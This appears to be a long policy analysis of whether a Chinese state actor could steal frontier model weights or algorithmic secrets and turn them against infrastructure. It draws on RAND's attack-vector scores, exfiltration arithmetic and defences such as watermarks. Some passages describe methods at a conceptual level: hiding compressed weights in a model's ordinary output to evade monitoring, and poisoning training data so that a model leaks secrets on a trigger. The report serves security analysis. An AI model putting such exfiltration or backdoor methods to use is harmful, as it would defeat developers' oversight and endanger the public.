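# Theft of Frontier AI by a Chinese State Actor and Its Use Against Critical Infrastructure

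## The concern, its premises and its terms

American companies build most of the world's frontier models, the AI systems that match or exceed the most capable of their time. The newest can find flaws in software and help an attacker break into networks. The concern is that an arm of the Chinese state could steal the technology behind such a model and use it to attack power grids, water systems, telephone networks and hospitals in the United States or allied countries, on a scale that China's hackers could not reach without it. Chinese theft of industrial secrets goes back decades, and Chinese state hackers already break into infrastructure networks. In August 2025 CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and its partners warned of a sustained Chinese campaign to gain long-term access to such networks around the world.

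Spelled out as an argument, the concern has five premises:

1. A Chinese state actor could obtain a frontier model's weights (the numbers that the model learned in training) or its developer's algorithmic secrets (the unpublished techniques for building it).
2. Either would give that actor a capability for attack that it would not otherwise soon have.
3. That capability would make large-scale disruption of infrastructure feasible, meaning outages across many operators at once, or for weeks, rather than an afternoon's trouble at one plant.
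4. Beijing would use it that way in some plausible circumstance, such as a war over Taiwan.
5. The measures now on offer against all this would lower the risk at a bearable cost.

The first four premises form a chain, so the probability that all four are true is the product of each one's probability given those before it. Someone who puts each of these probabilities at 70% gets 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Premise 5 is different because a precaution that takes little money or effort can be worth taking even against a danger with a 2% probability.

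### How each premise can fail alone

Premise 1 is false if a developer's filters catch a convincing phishing email to its staff and the next thousand attempts too, however useful the weights would have been. It is doubtful that real developers are that secure. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below level 3 on the think tank RAND's five-level security scale. Level 5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Reuters, whose summary of the report ran in The Jerusalem Post as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* (2026), could not verify it.

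Premise 2 fails if China can get the same capability without stealing it. In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), has hacking abilities in the class of Mythos, Anthropic's own model with unusually strong hacking skills (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. If Anthropic is right, a Chinese agency that wants Mythos-class hacking does not need to steal it. Cyberattacks could still cause blackouts in cities, and guarding American laboratories would not prevent them. The Financial Times' *China's own Mythos is coming* (2026) raises this version of the concern, in which China develops the capability itself.

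Premise 3 could fail even if the theft worked, the uplift was real and Beijing was willing to attack. For example, a stolen model might get attackers into the office networks of two hundred water companies in a week, but no customers would lose water if crews ran the pumps by hand until they had cleaned the computers.

Premise 4 fails if Beijing reserves its best tools for spying. In December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers with suspected ties to China had used an AI tool called Artex to enter systems at several US agencies, including the FBI and the CIA. According to El Español's *EEUU investiga si hackers vinculados a China piratearon* (2026), investigators had not established whether Beijing wanted anything beyond its usual reconnaissance, and China denied the accusation. An intelligence service that values the information it gets from a network has a reason not to reveal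 its presence by causing damage there.

On premise 5, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that secrecy around an American superintelligence project may be futile, since its energy use would reveal it and rivals would track the movements of well-known researchers. This is a stronger argument against trying to hide a project's existence than against guarding a file inside it. But a measure that works can still not be worth taking, for instance if it slows American developers until their competitors overtake them.

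### What a thief could take

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights are then stored in a file. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model (called inference) without the developer's safeguards, which are the filters and monitoring that block harmful requests. Algorithmic secrets are held partly in code and documents and partly in employees' heads, and they are useful only to someone who can train a model. Anyone with an account can collect a model's outputs, meaning its answers to questions, and train another model on them without breaking in. This is called distillation.

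| What the thief takes | What the thief still needs | What the thief ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Chips to run the model | The model as it stood on the day of the theft |
| Algorithmic secrets | Chips, data and staff for training | A better way to build models, including later ones |
| Outputs | A base model and chips to train it | An imitation of some of the original's abilities |

The premises apply differently to weights, secrets and outputs. An attacker with chips ready could use stolen weights within days. Turning secrets into a model takes months, but they stay useful for longer than any one set of weights. Premise 1, as stated above, does not cover outputs, but they matter to premise 2 because successful distillation is one way China could manage without stealing weights or secrets.

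### What the attack would aim at

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger safety, the economy or government. Typical examples, listed in Foreign Affairs' *China Is Winning the Cyberwar*, are hospitals, power grids, pipelines, water treatment plants and telecommunications. In a paper on the security of the AI sector, ARI (2026) calls for the government to designate that sector as critical infrastructure too. In this report, the term refers to the systems attacked after the theft, not to the AI companies that are stolen from.

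Utilities use two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) handles email, billing and customer records. Operational technology (OT) controls physical processes, such as opening valves, tripping circuit breakers and keeping the chlorine in drinking water at the right level. Most of what AI models have learned about hacking concerns ordinary software, which is closer to IT, whereas the worst physical effects require control of OT or at least interference with it. But the two are not fully separate. Operators sometimes shut down a working plant because they have lost its office systems, and the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, warns that even small rural operators now use shared cloud networks in which each account gives attackers another possible way in.

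### Who counts as a Chinese state actor

A state actor is a government agency, or a contractor or company that works on its orders or for its pay. The obvious candidate for the theft is the Ministry of State Security (MSS), which oversees China's intelligence service and secret police. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the ministry's head, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to China's own critical infrastructure, without alleging that anyone had used either against it. His worry is defensive and mirrors the American one, but it is also a motive for wanting a copy of such a model.

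The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has its own hackers and would fight any war that an attack on infrastructure was part of. One body might therefore steal a model and another use it. If so, the technology would have to pass between them. This may be a small obstacle, since Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* describes a highly coordinated ecosystem for sharing AI capabilities.

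Agencies also hire companies to hack for them. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company, with hacking for the MSS and for the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. Prosecutors alleged that the firm sometimes hacked on request and sometimes broke in on its own initiative and then looked for an official buyer, so that the state paid for some thefts it had not ordered.

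Arrangements like this make it hard for outsiders to tell who did what, and "China-linked", the label in the FBI's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), covers a range of relationships. The evidence of Chinese involvement in the Artex breaches is thin. TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data* explains that a developer who appears to be Chinese released the tool for authorised security testing. Researchers then found more than a thousand running copies, and criminals used it against the European Commission. The sources who suspected China cited the use of Artex among other early signs, but its use doesn't show who was responsible because anyone could download it.

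Private AI companies are harder to classify. In September 2026 CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) accused six of them (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies judged that this had happened "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". Knowing about the distillation is not the same as ordering it or paying for it, so this evidence does not make the companies state actors under the definition above.

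Some would call the distinction naive. Yusuf Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, points to Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and concludes that Chinese researchers abroad have little choice. The law is a good reason to think that a Chinese company would hand over a model if an agency asked for it, but it doesn't show that an agency has asked. Accounts of the same events can differ on that point. Mahmood writes that Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whom a US jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets, collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers, while The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race* describes him as building companies in China and pitching investors in Beijing.

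### Where the concern comes from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the theft half of the argument in June 2024, in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the work of human experts, in about three to four years. He reasoned that because a finished model is only a large file, one theft could cancel out trillions of dollars of investment. He argued that work on security had to begin at once, even though the model weights of 2024 were hardly worth stealing, because security that can hold off a state takes years to build.

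He thought protecting algorithmic secrets was even more urgent. The leading developers had stopped publishing their methods and were already working out the ones that AGI would need. He estimated that keeping those secrets could be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times more computing power, whereas US export controls on chips raised Chinese costs perhaps threefold. He predicted that without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. His remedies included data centres cut off from outside networks, vetted and closely watched staff, and constant test attacks by the NSA. He believed only the government could provide that level of protection.

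Aschenbrenner answered two objections that bear on premise 5. The first was that security slows research. He replied that a 10% slowdown puts one company at a disadvantage against its rivals, but the country is better off keeping a lead that grows at 90% speed than losing all of it to theft. The second was that America would stay ahead even if secrets leaked. He replied that a lead of one or two months leaves no time to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two years might leave enough.

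The 24 months Aschenbrenner gave for his prediction ended in June 2026. The main public evidence for it is Ding's conviction, for thefts in 2022 and 2023. A defender can fairly say that good espionage leaves no public record, but this also makes the prediction hard to check. The deadline depended on Aschenbrenner's forecast for AGI, and Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the assumptions behind that forecast needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner also took some reassurance from supposing that Beijing had not yet grasped what AGI would mean and so was not yet spying at full strength. This is harder to believe now that China's intelligence chief writes about Mythos by name.

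RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, which Aschenbrenner recommended, and the 2025 scenario AI 2027 kept attention on the subject. In March 2026, Foreign Affairs published *America's Endangered AI*, by Fred Heiding and former US national cyber director Chris Inglis. The article opens with Anthropic's disclosure that Chinese operators had used its models against about 30 organisations. The operators needed only access to the models, not stolen weights, so the episode supports premise 3 better than premise 1.

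The essay's evidence on theft is historical, chiefly a catalogue by researchers at Harvard and Berkeley of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024. Heiding and Inglis remark that the United States failed to protect its assets in every case, but that is because the catalogue lists only successful thefts, so it cannot show how many attempts failed. Heiding and Inglis propose tracking chips, monitoring what leaves a data centre, preventing any single employee from reaching the weights alone, and declaring a policy of answering large-scale AI theft with sanctions and, if necessary, cyber operations.

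Mahmood's brief appeared a month later from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. It goes further, describing a single coordinated campaign of distillation, theft, sabotage and steps towards nationalising China's AI industry. It raises infrastructure indirectly, through Mahmood's fear that Chinese operatives could corrupt an American model's training so that the model later plants weaknesses in the systems it helps to build. He wants minimum security standards for all American developers, protection for whistleblowers and practice attacks by the NSA. He also wants a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, to establish among other things how far the Chinese state supports the campaign. The request is sensible, but in making it Mahmood concedes that the brief's central claim is unsettled.

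None of the three sources contains the whole five-premise argument. Aschenbrenner was more concerned about losing a military lead than about a blackout, and the other two are mostly about protecting American technology. The case for premises 3 and 4 comes largely from people who study Chinese hacking, and above all from the discovery of the group Volt Typhoon in the networks of American utilities.

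### Who doubts it

Some doubters think that open models have made theft unimportant. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said in 2026 that a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was as good as the models OpenAI and Anthropic had "currently available". The Cipher Brief replies that the critical question is how China gets such models, and that it does so through espionage and distillation. That is a reasonable complaint about property, but the origin of the attacker's model makes no difference to a water company under attack. A better reply is that Sacks's comparison leaves out any models the American companies are holding back, which are the ones a thief would want most.

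Others accept that China could steal the weights but doubt that the theft would lead to a blackout. They argue that the hard parts of a large attack are learning how each plant's equipment behaves, patiently maintaining access to many networks, and causing physical effects that repair crews can't quickly reverse, and that a model that writes better attack code shortens only some of this work. This is an objection to premise 3, and it would still hold even if China were proven to have the weights already.

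The remaining doubters think the threat is exaggerated. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that treating AI as a national security matter helps create the dangerous rivalry that such talk is meant to describe. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, disputes the idea of a race with one finish line, arguing that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology. These arguments count against premise 5, since a crash programme of secrecy does more harm if it also speeds up an arms race, and perhaps against premise 4, if a calmer relationship would make an attack less likely. Neither argument shows that the weights are safe or that the grid is sturdy.

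## How model weights could be stolen

A frontier developer spends heavily on computing power, data and unpublished methods, and the model weights hold the result in one file. This is the main reason RAND (2024) worries more about the weights than about anything else a developer owns. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A thief who has the weights avoids those training costs and needs only computing power for inference and the architecture, the plan of how the model's parts fit together. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). Many employees know the architecture, and an expert might be able to work it out from the weights.

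The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Anthropic or OpenAI can close the account of a customer who keeps asking for attack code, but someone with a stolen copy can retrain it until it stops refusing such requests.

The size of model weights makes them harder to steal. An engineer can memorise a training method, but nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers. However, developers can't keep the weights offline, because customers expect to use the model over the internet at any hour. RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect weights, any one of which could give a thief a copy: training, research, the company's own internal use, the public service, and machines that another organisation runs on its own premises.

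### The routes in

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and 14 senior people at frontier AI companies. It used the interviews and published sources to compile 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. RAND found evidence for most of the vectors that they had been used in real attacks. It included a few others, mostly specific to AI, because most of the experts who commented thought they were likely to work soon, or because several experts reported attacks that had never become public.

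| Category | What the attacker does | A documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Uses software flaws to take control of a device | Spies used four zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor) to infect the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, a security company |
| Compromising credentials | Tricks people out of passwords, or finds or guesses them | Social engineering is the suspected start of the largest known breach of US federal data, at the Office of Personnel Management |
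| Undermining access control | Breaks the system that decides who gets in | In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, which issued digital certificates, forged some that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians |
| Bypassing security altogether | Finds a forgotten copy or a badly configured door | In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through one over-generous access token |
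| AI-specific attacks | Exploits the software that AI developers use, or the model's own answers | Attackers slipped a malicious component into a test version of PyTorch, a standard tool for building models |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Reaches isolated machines, or listens in | The security company ESET counted 17 families of malware, all suspected to be the work of states, that crossed into isolated networks on USB devices |
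| Physical access | Steals or tampers with equipment | A thief took a laptop holding the records of millions of US veterans |
| Supply chain | Gets in through a supplier | The SolarWinds attackers put hidden entrances into 18,000 organisations and then used them against more than 200 |
| Human intelligence | Bribes, blackmails or plants an employee | Linwei Ding's thefts from Google are the nearest public case in AI, though accounts differ on whether he worked with Chinese intelligence |

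None of these attackers took the weights of a frontier model, but the cases are evidence that their methods work, in several instances against organisations that had invested heavily in security. A theft of weights would probably combine several of these methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting algorithmic secrets, notes that real campaigns usually chain techniques from different categories.

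RAND's experts found the prospects of AI-specific attacks the hardest to judge. One such attack is model extraction, in which an attacker works out the weights from a large number of the model's answers. Some experts thought this very easy, while others thought it obviously infeasible. Researchers have recovered a single layer of some OpenAI models through ordinary paid access, which is far less than the whole model. RAND also counts distillation as an attack vector because its study covers mimicking a model as well as copying its weights.

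### Five classes of attacker

A teenager and an intelligence service might both send a phishing email, so a list of methods is of little use unless it also covers who can carry them out. RAND sorts operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each of which includes all the capabilities of the classes below it.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical example |
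|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited skill | Days | Up to $1,000 | A hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | Up to $1 million | A well-known criminal group, or a disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | An ordinary operation by a leading state agency |
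| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | One of the few top priorities of a leading state |

OC5 covers operations roughly as capable as, or less capable than, 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. These people have expertise years ahead of the public state of the art in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields. They can also use infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades, and powers such as legal cover and the interception of communications.

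China can mount both OC4 and OC5 operations, and which it uses depends on how badly Beijing wants the weights. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. The budget for an OC4 operation is about an eighth of the reported cost of training GPT-4.

The experts then helped RAND score each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, a 5 means more than 80%, and each score in between covers 20 percentage points. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, criminal gangs (OC3) get a 5 on two of the 38 vectors, ordinary state operations (OC4) on nine and top-priority state operations (OC5) on 20. All five human intelligence vectors score 5 for OC5. One of them, planting a job candidate, scores 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4.

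RAND's most quoted finding is that eight vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company could therefore defend itself against every criminal group and still be exposed to all eight, because it had no earlier reason to guard against them. They include planted employees, pressure on the organisation through people with leverage over it, getting past guards and locks, armed break-ins, and side channels (reading secrets from a machine's electrical or acoustic leakage). The exact number is slightly uncertain. Nine vectors in the table fit RAND's rule, and the extra one is probably military takeover, which scores above 1 only for OC5. Elsewhere in the same report, RAND gives the number as "about a dozen". "Infeasible" is also a strong word for a score that allows up to a 20% chance of success.

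A score of 5 means an 80% chance of completing one step toward the weights, not of stealing them. A theft that needed three such steps in a row would succeed about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%), though an attacker who fails at one step can often try again. The scores are also for an average technology company with only basic protection, and frontier developers should be harder targets.

RAND thinks its scores could just as well be too low. Its evidence comes from detected attacks, and the best state operations are the least likely to be detected. States also reuse tools they have already paid for, so attacking one more target costs them less than the tool's price suggests. RAND cites a Chinese law that makes researchers report newly found flaws to the state before they tell the vendor, along with reports that the state then exploits them. An attacker with fifty zero-days is more dangerous than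 one with two because it can break through several layers of defence one after another. However, the experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5, the classes that matter here, than about the lower classes.

### Getting the file out

Attackers who can read the weights on a server still have to transfer them out. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Transferring it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte per second, a slower rate that is less noticeable. Attackers therefore have to choose between speed and stealth, and a defender who limits and monitors outgoing traffic makes both harder to achieve.

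A smaller file would ease that choice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, asked how much smaller a thief could make it. They assume an attacker who already controls a server that runs the model but can't walk out with a disk. The attacker hides pieces of the file in the model's ordinary output to accounts that it secretly controls. The time needed, in days, is then

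T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction that remains after compression, E the number of bits that each account receives per day, N the number of accounts and s the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing on any given day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

One estimate of how long it would take to steal a model's weights by hiding them in its output assumes a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each. It also assumes that the attacker controls up to 200,000 accounts, can hide data in a tenth of the output, and has a 0.1% chance of being detected each day. If users receive only text, stealing the uncompressed weights takes about 6,000 days and almost certainly fails. Compressing the weights by a factor of 32 cuts the time to about 188 days and raises the chance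 of success to 83%. If users also receive one image a day, the theft takes about 118 days without compression and under four days with it.

These results depend heavily on the inputs. Raising the daily chance of detection from 0.1% to 1% lowers the 83% to about 15%. Reducing the number of accounts from 200,000 to 2,000 makes the compressed text-only theft take more than 50 years. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their formula ignores that a busier attacker is probably easier to spot. The model is most useful for showing which quantities matter, including file size, which defenders had mostly neglected.

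A thief can compress a model further than a business can, because the thief can accept a badly damaged model and repair it later with some extra training. A developer who shrinks a model to save money needs the small version to run well straight away. Brown and colleagues replaced groups of weights with references to a short list of typical values, then retrained the result. On Qwen2-1.5B, a small Chinese open-weight model, they cut the size from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9, whereas a leading conventional method at a similar size left it no better than guessing. The retraining used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in the original training.

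Brown and colleagues claim compression of 16 to 100 times in their abstract, but reducing 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14 times. The evidence that compression does little damage is also weaker for bigger models. On Qwen2-7B, a model with over four times as many weights, compression to about 1.5 bits cut the MMLU score from 70.5 to 48.5. They put far less work into repairing that model, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but a 22-point loss is not minimal. The most alarming figure, 160 times for a 70-billion-weight model, is based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, without full tests of whether the model still worked. They also did not test hacking, which takes long sequences of correct steps and may suffer more from small errors than a multiple-choice exam does.

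Developers also often store and serve models at 8 or even 4 bits, so compressing them further saves less. Going from 8 bits to 1.15 would shrink the one-terabyte file above about sevenfold, and transferring it at 1 megabyte per second would take under two days rather than nearly twelve. This would help a thief who has to transfer the file slowly, but would matter little to one who can use a fast connection for an afternoon.

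Brown and colleagues tried three defences. One was to train the weights to compress badly, but this made compression only 3 to 10% harder. Another was to keep rearranging the weights, without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. A capable attacker can undo much of this rearrangement, although doing so for a whole model proved much harder than for one layer.

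They preferred the third, a forensic watermark, which is a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a particular copy was in use. It takes a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark is also no use until the owner obtains the stolen copy. That might happen if a company sold the model as its own, but an intelligence service that ran it in secret would leave the owner nothing to inspect.

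### The record so far

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international panel of experts, identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have become public since. Weights have leaked, however. In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta had been sharing with approved researchers, turned up online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. RAND counts these as one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Both leaks show that weights cannot be recalled once they are out, but neither required breaking into the developer's servers, because the developer had already given the file to outsiders.

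According to press reports in April 2026, outsiders had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor. They could query the model, but the reports did not say that they had its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access, which would have been impossible with a stolen copy. The episode supports RAND's inclusion of vendors with access as an attack vector, which scores only 2 for criminal groups and 4 for OC5.

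Chinese hackers have breached Microsoft, the US State Department and American telephone companies, as The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* points out. The telephone breaches were so serious that officials advised the public to switch to encrypted messaging. AI companies are younger than any of these organisations and have less practice at fending off spies. But the intruders were mostly after emails, call records and conversations, which are far smaller than a frontier model and easier to copy out undetected.

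How reassuring the lack of a known theft is depends on how likely a theft would be to come to light. Suppose someone starts with a 30% belief that China has already stolen a frontier model's weights. The lack of a known theft should lower that belief to about 8% if four in five such thefts would have become public by now, but only to about 26% if one in five would have. Victims have reasons to keep a theft quiet, and RAND's evidence also favours the second assumption. RAND reports that most advanced intruders persist for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the great majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

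In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). This is indirect evidence that the weights of those models have not spread through China's AI industry, since a company that had them would have much less need to distil the models. The evidence is limited, because an intelligence service could hold a stolen model without giving it to Alibaba or DeepSeek. And even if nobody had stolen the weights by 2025, we could infer little about 2027, because models improve so fast that they would be more valuable to steal by then.

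### The theft in AI 2027

The best-known account of such a theft is AI 2027, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the newest model from an invented American company called OpenBrain, in February 2027. The thieves use an insider's credentials and copy pieces of the file from many servers at once, which is the fast option in the arithmetic above. An AI monitoring the company's traffic detects the theft too late to stop it. China wants the model mainly to speed up its own AI research, not to attack power or water systems.

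Romeo Dean, a co-author of the scenario, wrote the security forecast behind this part of it. He applies RAND's security levels to the leading developers and expects their protection to lag behind what a determined state can do. The scenario puts OpenBrain at about level 2 in early 2026. The company's next goal is level 3, which means protection against criminal syndicates and insiders, while protection against states is still far off.

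If the Financial Times' sources are right that Anthropic and OpenAI are at security level 3, the scenario's security forecast has been close to correct so far, which supports the first premise. At that level, both companies would be vulnerable to an ordinary operation by a leading state agency, as well as to a top-priority one. The forecast of a theft in February is harder to test. That date has not yet arrived, and the scenario presents the theft as one plausible course of events, so the absence of a theft that month would not refute it.

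## How algorithmic secrets could be taken

A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but it can't do that with its algorithmic secrets, which its researchers discuss in meetings and take home in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in the study that RAND published in July 2026, call these secrets algorithmic insights. They mean novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or similar qualities, and they sort them by the stage at which a developer uses them:

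- Pretraining and training techniques include new architectures, better training algorithms, ways of cleaning data on a large scale, and scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power.
- Post-training techniques improve a model after its main training, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer.
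- Inference techniques make a finished model cheaper to run or better at its work. They include scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

Post-training and inference techniques matter most for hacking in the short run. They are cheap enough for a small team to apply to a model that anyone can download. For instance, a Chinese agency could combine stolen scaffolding for hacking tasks with a Chinese open-weight model, without needing American weights or a big training run.

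The definition excludes weights, raw data and anything already public. However, someone who has stolen a model's weights can work out some of the techniques used to build it.

### What makes a technique hard to keep secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how hard a technique is to protect (size, access, medium and observability) and two that affect how much a thief would want it (transferability and shelf life).

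| Property | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Size | People can memorise and repeat a small idea | A prompt format fits in a few sentences, while a custom training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Everyone who works with a technique could leak it | A few researchers can share a method privately until engineers need it too |
| Medium | The place where a technique is kept determines which attacks work | Hackers can copy code from a laptop, but knowledge in someone's head has to come out in conversation |
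| Observability | Outsiders can sometimes infer a technique from the product | Rivals could see that reasoning models work through a problem before answering, while a subtle training trick may leave no sign |
| Transferability | A technique that works on many kinds of model is worth more | A general training method is more tempting than a trick for one type of chip |
| Shelf life | A technique loses value when something better replaces it or others discover it | Some techniques give an advantage for weeks, others for years |

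RAND found no strong link between how valuable a technique is and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, is one of the most important ideas in the field. Participants in RAND's study said an idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Limits on outgoing traffic slow the theft of a terabyte of weights, but they don't stop the theft of a technique that fits in one email.

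A technique also tends to exist in several forms, and a thief needs only one. A training recipe, for example, may be in the code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it.

### The routes to a technique

RAND consulted 20 experts in AI research, AI safety, and hardware and software security, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. It combined their judgments with published cases and its earlier work on the theft of model weights to compile a list of 44 attack vectors, grouped into the same nine categories it had used for weights. Most of the vectors are also the same, because someone who can break into a server can usually steal either weights or algorithmic secrets.

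Six vectors are new, mostly because people can pass on a technique in conversation. They include former employees, people reading a screen over someone's shoulder, surveillance from inside or outside a building, and elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in a seemingly ordinary conversation. In the sixth, more exotic vector, an attacker corrupts a model's training data so that the model outputs its developer's secrets when the attacker triggers it.

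The experts rated human intelligence threats, along with weaknesses in staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from hobbyists to top-priority state operations. They worried a great deal about careless talk. An engineer can give away a technique at a conference or over a drink without being bribed, hacked or threatened. AI researchers also work in homes, shared offices and hotels, where a company can't control who is nearby. An internal coding assistant can also leak a restricted technique if it can read the whole codebase and answers questions from staff who lack that access.

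This finding is easy to overstate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, social engineering and tampered open-source software as examples of vectors that even an amateur could exploit. A hobbyist with $1,000 can take advantage of a careless engineer but can hardly plant a spy on the staff. The scores are also less precise than they look. Each expert gave a yes or no on each vector, and RAND converted the totals to a five-point scale, so a high score means that most of the experts thought a route feasible, not that any one attempt is likely to work.

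If amateurs can exploit so many of these routes, a state's advantage is mostly patience. One remark at a party rarely contains enough to rebuild a training pipeline, but an intelligence service can collect such remarks for years and have specialists piece them together with stolen documents.

### What a stolen technique is worth

A thief can run stolen weights immediately, but they lose value as better models come out. Using a stolen technique takes chips, data and engineers, but the thief can apply it to one model after another. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Someone who stole it before publication would have had no new model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterward.

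For an attack on the power grid next month, stolen weights would clearly be more useful than stolen techniques. Techniques suit a state that expects to compete for years, and China can use them better than most thieves could because its companies already train strong models. RAND points to DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks while needing roughly a tenth of the computing power and budget. Good techniques made up for some of the missing hardware, but hardware still mattered. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion.

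The saving from a theft can be estimated roughly. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who obtains m months' worth of techniques can divide the computing power needed by

2^(m/8)

For 16 months of techniques, the multiplier is 2² = 4. A Chinese developer that was 16 months behind and stole every technique it lacked could use 10,000 chips to train a model that would otherwise have taken 40,000 chips for the same length of time.

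Most real thefts would save less than this. The thief might not get all the techniques or make them all work, and published papers would already contain some of them. If half of those 16 months of progress was public, the theft would save a factor of two. The eight-month figure also predates reasoning models. RAND cites a newer paper, *The Price of Progress* (November 2025) by Hans Gundlach and three co-authors, to support a gain of about threefold a year. At that rate, 16 months of techniques would save a factor of 4.3, close to the older estimate. But the newer paper is about the falling cost of running models, so it doesn't directly confirm a figure for training them.

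Aschenbrenner's claim that secrets could be worth ten to a hundred times more computing power looks high by this measure. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a tenfold saving takes about 27 months of progress and a hundredfold saving about 53. American developers seem unlikely to be that far ahead in technique if, as Anthropic claims, a Chinese model already has hacking abilities comparable to Mythos's. Aschenbrenner could reply that he meant breakthroughs that nobody had yet made.

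### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the best-documented theft of AI secrets with a Chinese connection. Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

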